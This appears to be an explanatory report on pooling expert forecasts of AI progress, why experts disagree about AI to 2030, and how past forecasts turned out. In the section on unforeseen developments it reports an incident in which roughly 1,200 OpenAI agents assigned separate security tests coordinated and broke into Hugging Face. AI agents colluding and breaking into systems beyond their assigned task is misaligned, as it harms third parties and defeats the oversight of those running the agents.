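2. They choose a type of curve. For a quantity with a floor and a ceiling, such as a percentage, they use a beta distribution. For a quantity with only one limit, such as investment in dollars, they use a gamma distribution.
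3. They adjust the curve to the answers. Each type of curve has two parameters, which together set its position, width and skew. A computer searches for the pair that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the curve's three percentiles and the expert's. Two parameters can't usually match three answers exactly, so most curves miss slightly.
4. They average the curves. At each possible outcome, the pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' curves, using the same weights that correct for who answered the survey. The researchers then draw random samples from the pooled distribution to find its percentiles.

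### Splitting the variance

The variance of a distribution is the average squared distance of outcomes from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The variance of a pooled distribution follows a rule called the law of total variance:

total variance = mean of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

The variance of the pooled forecast is the mean of the experts' variances, which measures uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which measures disagreement. If we pick an expert at random and draw an outcome from her distribution, the outcome minus the pooled mean equals the outcome minus her own mean, plus her mean minus the pooled mean. Squaring this sum gives the squares of the two differences and a cross term, which averages zero because each expert's outcomes fall above and below her own mean by equal amounts on average.

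If three equally weighted experts give forecasts with means of 10, 20 and 30 and standard deviations of 6, 8 and 10, the pooled mean is 20.

| Expert | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance | Squared distance from the pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 36 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 8 | 64 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 20 | | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The total variance is 66.7 + 66.7 = 133.3, half from each expert's uncertainty and half from disagreement between the experts. The pooled standard deviation is about 11.5, which is larger than that of any of the three experts.

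The actual split in LEAP is very similar. Across all questions on which experts could give a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to individual forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between forecasters.

These percentages are shares of the total variance and don't show how large it is. If the three experts had means of 1, 2 and 3 and standard deviations of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the total variance would be 1.33 instead of 133.3, but the split would still be half and half.

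The shares can be misleading on their own, as in the forecasts of AI-assisted work hours. The pooled standard deviation rises from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030, while the share due to within-forecaster uncertainty falls from 65% to 53%. Experts are still less sure about 2030 than about 2025. Multiplying the shares by the total variances gives the uncertainty component a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for 2025 and 16 points for 2030. Its share falls because disagreement grows even faster, from about 3.4 points to 15.

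The split also varies by question. Uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance in forecasts of how many US ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide in 2030. It accounts for 41% in forecasts of the share of that year's sales revenue from newly approved US drugs that will come from drugs discovered with AI.

The split excludes yes-or-no questions because panellists answer them with a single probability rather than a range. Experts can still disagree widely on these questions. A quarter of them gave less than a 30% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

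The choice of curve also affects the split. Half of each expert's probability lies outside her 25th and 75th percentiles, and she hasn't specified how it is distributed there. Distant outcomes strongly affect the variance because their distances from the mean are squared. Suppose an expert gives 40, 50 and 60 as her 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A normal distribution with those percentiles has a variance of about 220. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, fits them equally well but has a variance of about 416. If every expert's range were this wide and the variance between experts were 220, uncertainty would make up 50% of the total with normal curves and 65% with Laplace curves. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails, and also report two ranges that need no fitted curves.

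### Three ranges for the same forecast

LEAP gives three ranges to go with the median expert's forecast of 18% for AI-assisted work hours in 2030.

| Range | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3–34.6% | 25th and 75th percentiles of the pooled distribution | Where does the middle half of the panel's combined probability lie? |
| 9–30% | 25th and 75th percentiles of the experts' median forecasts | How far apart are the experts' central forecasts? |
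| 9–28% | Median of the experts' 25th percentiles and median of their 75th percentiles | Roughly how unsure is a typical expert? |

The ranges of 9–30% and 9–28% measure different things, although they are nearly the same. The 9–30% range is the range of the experts' medians, so it would not change if every expert were completely certain of her own figure. The 9–28% range could come from a panel on which everyone gave identical answers.

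Murphy and colleagues caution against reading 9–28% as an ordinary confidence interval. The median 25th percentile and the median 75th percentile may come from different experts, so perhaps nobody gave that range. For example, three experts with ranges of 1–30, 10–12 and 15–20 would produce a combined range of 10–20, which is 10 points wide, although the median width of their own ranges is 5 points. The researchers plan to report a better measure, the typical gap between an expert's 25th and 75th percentiles.

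The pooled range is about 27 points wide, compared with 21 for the medians and 19 for the typical expert, because it includes both disagreement among experts and each expert's own uncertainty. If every distribution were normal, the pooled width would be √(21² + 19²), or about 28 points. The real distributions are skewed, but the pooled width is still fairly close to that figure.

LEAP's main charts of expert forecasts can mislead readers about how uncertain each expert is. The charts have shaded bands around a central line, as many economic forecasts do, but the bands show only the spread of the experts' median forecasts. A narrow band would mean that the experts agreed, even if each was very unsure. The captions do say that the bands are not confidence intervals.

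Which range to use depends on the purpose. The range of medians shows how much the advice might change if a government consulted a different expert. The typical expert's range shows roughly how much uncertainty each expert would express. The pooled range best summarizes the panel's forecasts, but the outcome does not necessarily have a 50% chance of falling inside it.

### What changes when the curves are combined differently

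Grace and colleagues combine the dates in the AI Impacts survey in a similar way. They fit a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, then take the mean of the curves' probabilities for each year.

In 2024 Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts to see which of these choices matter. He found that many of the individual curves fitted the answers badly. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can match two of a respondent's answers exactly but usually not all three, and in the worst cases the fitting procedure ignored the third. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor.

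To improve the fits, Adamczewski tried a different measure of error, other standard curves, and flexible curves that pass through all three answers. Each changed the combined forecast very little, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

Replacing the mean with the median had a much larger effect. Suppose three respondents give a 1%, 5% and 90% chance that a milestone will be reached by a certain year. The mean is 32%, mostly because of the third respondent, and the median is 5%. Adamczewski compared the two methods for HLMI, full automation of labour and four single occupations. In every case the median was lower than the mean in early years and higher in later ones, so the median forecast was concentrated in a shorter period.

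He also combined the questions about tasks and occupations, giving each equal weight. The table shows the years in which the combined probability reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

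His recalculated midpoint for full automation is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The 80% date of 2843 results from averaging the answers. For 2080 and 2100, the answers about full automation cluster near 0% and near 100%, and the people who think it very unlikely keep the mean below 80% for centuries, whatever the others expect.

The shorter span of 2048 to 2103 does not show that the respondents were more certain than the original analysis suggested. If everyone's curves had the same shape and differed only in their dates, the median curve would be the middle respondent's own curve and would leave out all the disagreement, which the mean includes. Adamczewski himself has very low confidence that the median is the better choice.

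Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would let a few enormous answers dominate the result. Among respondents who gave the number of years until HLMI was 90% likely, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000 years.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%, and lowering the 1% to 0.1% reduces it to 1.0%. The same change lowers the ordinary mean only from 5.5% to 5.05%. However, many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the geometric mean zero. Setting limits on extreme answers avoids this, but the choice of limits then largely determines the result.

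The charts in the original analysis also show a 95% confidence band, which is a fourth kind of spread. It measures how precisely the survey estimates the *average* curve, and it shrinks as more people answer. Grace and colleagues explain that the 2023 band was narrower than the 2022 one because the sample was larger, not because opinions had converged. A band holding 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Adamczewski recommends showing the middle half of respondents instead. With both questions combined, the probabilities in that middle half range from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

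Some of this spread comes from the survey's two question formats rather than from the respondents' opinions. Two people with the same vague idea of the future could appear to disagree because they answered in different formats. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion here unstable rather than divided.

Respondents themselves didn't seem to think they were far apart. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, and only 10% said "a lot".

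### Why the pooled range can be too wide

Averaging can also produce a forecast that is too cautious, even when every expert is well calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two forecasters each have a separate instrument whose signal is four times as common before rain as before a dry day. When both instruments give the signal, each forecaster says 80%, so the average is 80%. Someone who knew about both signals would multiply the odds, 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and forecast a 94% chance of rain.

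Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that this is a general problem. Any weighted average of two or more different, well-calibrated probability forecasts is badly calibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too far from 0% and 100%. According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Hora proved in 2004 that the average of two calibrated density forecasts, which are full curves like LEAP's, is also badly calibrated.

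Pooling full probability distributions can overstate uncertainty even when each forecaster's variance is correct. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent parts, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Ines can see the first part and Paul the second. Each forecasts the value of the part they can see, with a correct variance of 100 for the part they can't. The average of their two forecasts misses the outcome by half the sum of the parts, so its expected squared error is 50. But the pooled distribution has an expected variance of 150, of which 100 comes from their individual uncertainty and 50 from their disagreement. If the parts are normally distributed, the pooled distribution's 50% range will contain the outcome about three-quarters of the time.

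Knüppel and Krüger (2021) derive the general rule in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*. Let *V* be the experts' average variance and *D* the variance of their means. Whatever the outcome, the average of the experts' squared errors equals the squared error of their average forecast plus *D*. If the experts' variances match their squared errors in the long run, the average forecast has an expected squared error of *V* − *D*. The pooled variance is *V* + *D*, which is too large by 2*D*.

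Under this rule, *V* − *D* is zero when the variance splits evenly, so the experts' own variances could be right only if their average forecast were always exactly correct. Where disagreement exceeds uncertainty, as it does in LEAP for sales of AI-discovered drugs, the expected squared error would have to be negative, which is impossible. Calibrated experts may disagree that much on a few questions by chance, but not on average over many. LEAP's near-even split therefore suggests, even before the outcomes are known, that its experts give ranges that are too narrow. This inference is tentative because the variances depend on the fitted tails.

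Knüppel and Krüger acknowledge that the pool's extra width may be useful if individual ranges are too narrow. When disagreement between experts accounts for half of the pooled variance, that variance is about right if the experts' squared errors average three times the variances they gave. The pool is too wide if the errors are smaller and too narrow if they are larger, which can't be determined until the outcomes are known.

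Knüppel and Krüger propose moving every expert's curve to the pooled mean before averaging, which removes the disagreement between the experts' means. In the example with means of 10, 20 and 30, the variance would fall from 133.3 to 66.7. This method did better than ordinary averaging in their simulations and in forecasts of inflation. They designed it for forecasts whose variances are about right, such as those from statistical models, so it would be risky for a panel of overprecise experts. Ranjan and Gneiting instead correct the averaged probabilities with a formula that must be fitted to a record of forecasts and outcomes. Murphy and colleagues accept that their pooled distribution may not be the most accurate way to combine the forecasts, but they use it to describe the panel's opinions, which it does well.

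### Whether disagreement can stand in for uncertainty

Many surveys collect only a central forecast from each person. Economists who lacked better data have often used the spread of those forecasts as a measure of how unsure people are. A few economic surveys ask for both central forecasts and probabilities, so researchers can test whether the spread is a good measure of that uncertainty.

*The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (Rich and Tracy, 2017) uses the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, which began in 1999 and receives about 50 replies each time. Respondents forecast inflation, economic growth and unemployment, and assign probabilities to a set of intervals for each. Rich and Tracy found little connection between the width of a person's one-year-ahead probability distribution and how far that person's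 forecast was from everyone else's.

Researchers found that the width of a forecaster's range is largely a personal habit. Some forecasters give wide ranges and others narrow ones, and these differences persist from survey to survey. Disagreement between forecasters depends much more on the survey date, rising and falling across the whole group.

Earlier studies, which compared group averages, had mixed results on whether disagreement among forecasters tracks their uncertainty. In the main American survey, Zarnowitz and Lambros found a modest positive link in 1987, and Giordani and Söderlind found a stronger one in 2003. Critics objected that the 2003 study fitted normal curves to the answers of people who had used only one or two intervals, too few to determine a curve. Lahiri and Sheng found in 2010 that disagreement and uncertainty moved together only in calm periods. In a Bank of England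 survey, Boero and colleagues found little support in 2008 for using disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty, but found a strong correlation once they added data from the financial crisis. Rich and Tracy conclude that disagreement is not a reliable proxy, since a proxy has to work in ordinary times as well as in a crisis.

Rich and Tracy found that people whose forecasts were further from the rest tended to be less accurate and to revise their forecasts more in the next survey. People who gave wider ranges revised their distributions less than others did, and their central forecasts were no less accurate.

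These results come from one-year forecasts of quantities with long statistical records, so they may not fully apply to forecasts of AI in 2030. In LEAP's forecasts of work hours, uncertainty and disagreement both grow as the date gets further away. This doesn't show that the two are related among forecasts for the same date, and the economic evidence gives no reason to assume that they are. The "highly heterogeneous" views in the OECD interviews are therefore weak evidence of how unsure each interviewee was.

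If individual AI experts also tend to give consistently wide or consistently narrow ranges, a panel's measured uncertainty could rise just because people who give narrow ranges drop out. This is another reason to track changes only among people who answered both surveys.

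## Why experts are unsure about progress to 2030

The OECD's interviewees gave several reasons for their low confidence, from doubts about current methods to the possibility of new ideas, but the interviews don't show how much each reason mattered to them. The eighth LEAP wave could have helped, because it asked panellists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the Forecasting Research Institute mentions that question in its summary without giving results.

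Each of these doubts affects the rate at which AI improves. Even a small doubt about that rate matters a great deal by 2030.

### From a growth rate to a forecast

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time for the time horizon at a 50% success rate of 196.5 days if the trend starts in 2019, 130.8 days if it starts in 2023, and 88.6 days if it starts in 2024. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The end of 2030 is 1,790 days after that release, so if the time horizon doubles every *d* days, it will reach 12 × 2^(1,790/*d*) hours by then.

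| Doubling time | Doublings by the end of 2030 | Time horizon in hours | In working years of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 9.1 | 6,600 | 3.3 |
| 130.8 days | 13.7 | 158,000 | 79 |
| 88.6 days | 20.2 | 14.5 million | about 7,200 |

The longest doubling time is a little over twice the shortest, but the results differ by a factor of about 2,200. They illustrate how sensitive the calculation is to the doubling time and are not forecasts. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and all three results are far above that.

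Even a 10% error in the middle doubling time could make the result as low as 67,000 hours or as high as 453,000. An error in the starting point matters less, since halving the 12 hours only halves the result.

The three doubling times also predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If a 20% cut applied only to the last point of a two-year trend with a doubling time of 88.6 days, the doubling time would rise to about 92 days, and the projection for 2030 would fall from 14.5 million hours to 8.4 million.

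Experts don't seem to extrapolate the trend in this way. LEAP panellists surveyed in spring 2026 were told that the best system had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate. The median expert gave 2030 as the year by which a system was 50% likely to reach eight hours. That takes 2.4 doublings, which would happen by August 2027 even at the slowest of METR's three rates. A date in 2030 implies a doubling time of roughly 18 to 23 months. Panellists may have expected the trend to slow sharply, or they may not have done the calculation.

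The OECD extrapolated from 137 minutes with a doubling time of seven months. In its accelerating scenario, each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take 7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months, and the curve has no finite value after that. Counting from late 2025, the 70 months end in the second half of 2031, shortly after the period the scenario covers.

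Hobbs and colleagues avoid absurd values by stopping at tasks that take one month, beyond which they assume the time horizon is no longer a useful measure. But the dates they give for other rates of acceleration seem to depend on much longer tasks. Without acceleration, the trend passes one month in the second half of 2030, yet they say it would reach the fastest scenario by 2037. By then the time horizon would have doubled about twenty times, from 137 minutes to more than two million hours.

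### Returns to larger training runs

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that it gets better at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Researchers have found that prediction errors fall at a regular rate as developers add parameters, data and computing power (compute), and they call these patterns scaling laws. The compute used for leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and larger training runs drove most of the progress up to 2023.

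Scaling laws describe past data, and they may not hold for much larger models. They also describe a model's error in predicting text, which could keep falling without the model becoming much more useful.

So far, the link between compute and broader ability has looked steady. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and reports that the score rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The estimated slope implies that each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points, so steady progress depends on exponential growth in compute or in how efficiently developers use it. The newest part of the line is the least certain, because good estimates of training compute are scarce for models released since 2024.

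Two OpenAI models from 2025 show why the evidence is hard to interpret. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, cost $150 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text). On a public site where people compare answers, users did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o, which cost $10 per million and was probably much smaller. They did not prefer GPT-5 to the older models either.

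GPT-5 disappointed some users, but it scored 99.6% on a mathematics competition for high-school students, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. It could also complete coding tasks that take people 26 minutes with an 80% success rate, compared with 2 minutes for GPT-4o. Users may have disliked its cooler tone, or they may not have needed help with competition mathematics. GPT-5's low price suggests that OpenAI designed it for efficiency rather than size, in which case it is a poor test of scaling. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know how much compute OpenAI used to train it.

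Researchers also disagree about what models learn. Some think that models mostly memorise examples and fill in the gaps between them, which would limit what larger versions of the same design can do. Others have found signs that models form abstract concepts and combine them in new ways. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that models reason to some extent, but that it is uncertain how reliable, general and affordable this reasoning is.

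### Whether reasoning carries over to untested tasks

A newer source of progress is training models to reason step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, developers have given models large numbers of problems whose answers a computer can check, and used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning that leads to correct answers. They also let models use more compute on each answer.

The method works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and much of programming. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. It is less clear how much the method helps with teaching a student or designing a building, where nobody can check the result automatically. Hobbs and colleagues report that gains from this training appear to generalise less well than those from larger training runs.

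There is some evidence of wider ability. On a test of precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, expert graders rated AI output at least as good as a human professional's in 47.6% of cases. However, precisely specified tasks leave out much of what makes professional work difficult.

The OECD's interviewees disagreed about whether these gains would extend to long plans in complex, changing environments. They also disagreed about creativity. Some expected more reinforcement learning and longer tasks to produce it, while others thought current designs could not achieve it.

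In September 2026, it was still an open question how widely training on checkable results would generalise. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) raise it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They note that AI research suits this kind of training well, because an AI system can change some code and quickly measure the effect. In biology, a system may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

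Cunningham and colleagues' model separates narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow abilities could accelerate while broad ones do not. Forecasters could therefore agree about how fast AI will improve at programming but disagree about how fast it will improve at most other work.

Part of the recent growth may also be impossible to repeat. Developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold a year, starting from a small share of the total. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that, at this rate, reasoning training would take up all available training compute in 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

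### Chips, power, data and money

Hobbs and colleagues rely on a 2024 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The analysis found that training runs could keep growing at the current rate until 2030, when the largest would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's did.

Such a run might draw about 6 gigawatts of power, compared with about 20 gigawatts for all data centres in the United States at the time of the analysis. Developers would probably have to spread the work over several sites, as Google did for its Gemini Ultra model. Power is likely to be the first constraint, around 2030, with chip production and data becoming constraints at about the same time or slightly later. The analysis therefore supports continued growth through most of the period, but nobody has attempted a run of this size, and the estimates for each constraint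 are very uncertain.

Data may run short sooner. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. Developers can add images, video and synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves. Synthetic data is most useful where a computer can check it, so how much it helps more broadly depends on how well reasoning training carries over to other tasks.

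Progress also depends on investors' willingness to fund it. The cost of compute for leading training runs rose 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 170. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue, so a change in those expectations could slow progress before any physical limit does. They cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. AI companies' revenue has nevertheless roughly tripled each year.

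Better algorithms could make up for a shortage of compute. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. But estimates of this rate vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that efficiency triples each year in the main stage of training, and others that it grows 3.5-fold or tenfold a year across the whole development process. Over five years, threefold annual growth would multiply efficiency by 243, and tenfold growth would multiply it by 100,000.

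Algorithmic progress may depend on compute. Some analysis suggests that the most important recent ideas improve large models a lot but small models only a little, so researchers without growing compute might not discover the next such idea. Other analysis finds that limits on compute would not slow algorithmic progress much. If the first view is right, a shortage of power or money would slow both the growth of compute and algorithmic progress.

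### Memory and continual learning

AI models generally don't learn from their work as people do, because their parameters usually stay fixed after release. A model can use new information within a conversation, but only what fits in its context window, which in some systems holds as much text as eight novels. It loses this information when the conversation ends or the window overflows. Models can also overlook important information inside the window because they tend to focus on recent or prominent passages.

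Developers have partial solutions for continual learning. A system can keep notes in a database and search them later. Developers can also train a model further on new data, edit particular facts inside it, or retrain it from scratch. Edits can have side effects that are hard to predict, and retraining is slow and expensive. People usually have to start and direct these changes, so the system isn't learning continually by itself.

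Memory matters more as tasks get longer. A model can write a short program without remembering earlier work, but someone who works on a project for a month learns which colleagues to ask, which approaches have failed and what the client really wants. If models' memory remains poor, they might keep improving at self-contained tasks but still be unable to take over many jobs.

The OECD's interviewees saw memory and learning as a key weakness of AI, and they were unsure whether extending current methods would be enough to fix it. Better search over larger context windows might gradually come close to human learning, or the problem might need a new idea. They were also unsure whether AI will form reliable models of the physical world. Some expected sensors and video to provide them, while others thought systems that learn from correlations need a different design to understand causes.

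In September 2026 Chan and colleagues still had no empirical evidence on which research tasks would remain hard to automate.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI systems already do a large part of the work of building their successors. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, according to which AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026, AI did 26% of the company's research and development work by itself, with people supervising only in broad terms, up from 1% in March. If better systems do more of the research that produces still better ones, progress could speed itself up. Chan and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress happening in months or less.

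Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with *r*, the returns to research effort. Suppose that AI does all AI research, and that each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. If twice as many researchers finish the same work in half the time, the time each doubling takes changes as follows.

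| *r* | Work needed for the next doubling | Time needed with twice the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times as much | 1.19 times as long |
| 1.0 | 2 times as much | The same |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times as much | 0.89 times as long |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times as much | 0.72 times as long |

Progress fades when *r* is below 1 and accelerates when it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The OECD's 10% speed-up per doubling is close to what an *r* of 1.2 gives in this simple example, although a doubling of efficiency differs from a doubling of task length.

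The estimates of *r* rely on limited historical data. Progress could also be held back by a lack of compute, which researchers need to test their ideas. Nobody knows whether the necessary experiments grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, regardless of how many AI researchers there are.

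Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep accelerating progress without any growth in staff or compute. In their model, it is strong enough if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which they set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
- the proportional increase in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
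- the response of the index to greater algorithmic efficiency, which they estimate at 6.5.

For the product to exceed 1, the second number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Their rough estimate is 9%, which makes the product about 0.6. By this calculation, AI speeds up research but cannot yet sustain an acceleration by itself. They say the effect has been growing and might soon pass the threshold.

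Their conclusion is sensitive to the first number, and published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows differ enough to reverse it. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, while research effort still triples, the first number rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, an estimate they list for training at the largest scale, the threshold rises to about 18%, well above 9%.

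The 9% figure is also weak because it comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. In one randomised trial that Hobbs and colleagues describe, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although the developers believed they had worked faster. Other trials found gains of 26% and 30%. All these trials date from 2025 or earlier and tested older tools, so they are better evidence that self-reports can mislead than that current systems don't help.

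The two September papers are compatible. Chan and colleagues mainly consider what would happen after full automation, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is today. Chan and colleagues also say the threshold has not been reached but is probably getting closer. However, they cite an earlier version of the other paper for this, so it is not an independent finding.

An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose developing a model involves two necessary processes, each using half the compute. If AI eliminated the compute needed for one, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI is likely to help more with some parts of the work than others.

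Experts also can't resolve this uncertainty just by watching how fast AI improves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements can start to amplify one another before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid without such amplification, for example because of more compute. Two experts could therefore see the same rapid progress in 2026 and reasonably make very different forecasts for 2030.

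### What nobody has thought of

A forecaster can estimate when power will run short, but can't list the ideas that researchers have not had.

The transformer, a model design introduced in 2017, made modern language models possible and accounts for more than 10% of the gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gains, however, came from other innovations. If progress usually comes from many moderately important ideas, the overall trend may stay fairly steady even though each idea is a surprise. A forecast that relies on one particular breakthrough, such as a solution to continual learning, is much less secure.

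Surprises can also slow progress. Very large training runs might fail for reasons that don't appear at smaller scales. Cunningham and colleagues warn that regulation might substantially slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for acceleration are met. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests coordinated and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. An event like that could lead to restrictions that extrapolations of task lengths would not have included.

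Unknown developments are a good reason to widen a forecast's range in both directions, but they don't determine how much wider it should be. Two careful experts could add very different margins, and neither could point to data that proved the other wrong.

### Missing data and unclear measures

Some of this uncertainty would shrink if AI companies published more. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is divided between staff, data and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no data on how much the companies spend on running AI systems for research. Companies could also randomly vary the staff and compute that research teams receive, and compare the results. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking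 managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Better data of this kind would narrow the range of plausible growth rates, but it wouldn't settle what "progress" means. Most forecasts rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Once systems score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer show further improvement. Scores may also be inflated because models saw the answers during training or because developers tuned them to a particular test. Poor quality control can make the scores meaningless.

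Benchmarks also leave out much of what people do at work. Hobbs and colleagues note that most benchmarks avoid tasks that are long, ambiguous, interactive or hard to check. Time horizons were partly a response to the lack of long tasks, but METR's current tasks are too short to measure the best systems reliably. Longer tasks would help, but a task that takes a person a year is expensive to test and difficult to define.

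Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on the choice of task. Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated time horizons for seven kinds of task, using doubling times that ranged from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for driving without human intervention. Over five years, the first rate gives 24 doublings and the second gives three. People could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether AI is progressing quickly, if some care about scientific reasoning and others about driving.

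## How past expert forecasts of AI have turned out

Experts may have good reasons to be unsure and still give ranges too narrow to include the actual outcome. Comparing their forecasts with results shows whether this has happened. The OECD interviews produced no numerical forecasts, but researchers can now check AI forecasts from three other groups: participants in a 2022 tournament, the LEAP panel, and several hundred volunteers who forecast the events of 2025.

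### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results in AI.

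| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
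| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts' probabilities for the three benchmarks are unremarkable individually, but bad luck is a less plausible explanation for all four results together. If the results were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a one in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' would imply about one in 32,000.

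However, the results weren't independent, because better language models helped with all of them. At the other extreme, if a single cause decided all four, the chance of seeing them all would equal the chance of the least likely one, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The right figure is somewhere between these extremes. Bad luck may explain the experts' forecasts, but it is a less likely explanation for the superforecasters'.

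The participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. So the participants did not underrate new technology in general. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

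Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, so its overall success is no reason to use it to forecast AI.

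Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing one kind of forecaster over the other. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but it didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation either.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP began in 2025, when its panellists had already seen three years of rapid progress. Its experts' median forecasts still seem to have underestimated AI progress on several tests.

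| Forecast | Median expert | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), best score in 2026 | 14% | 33% |
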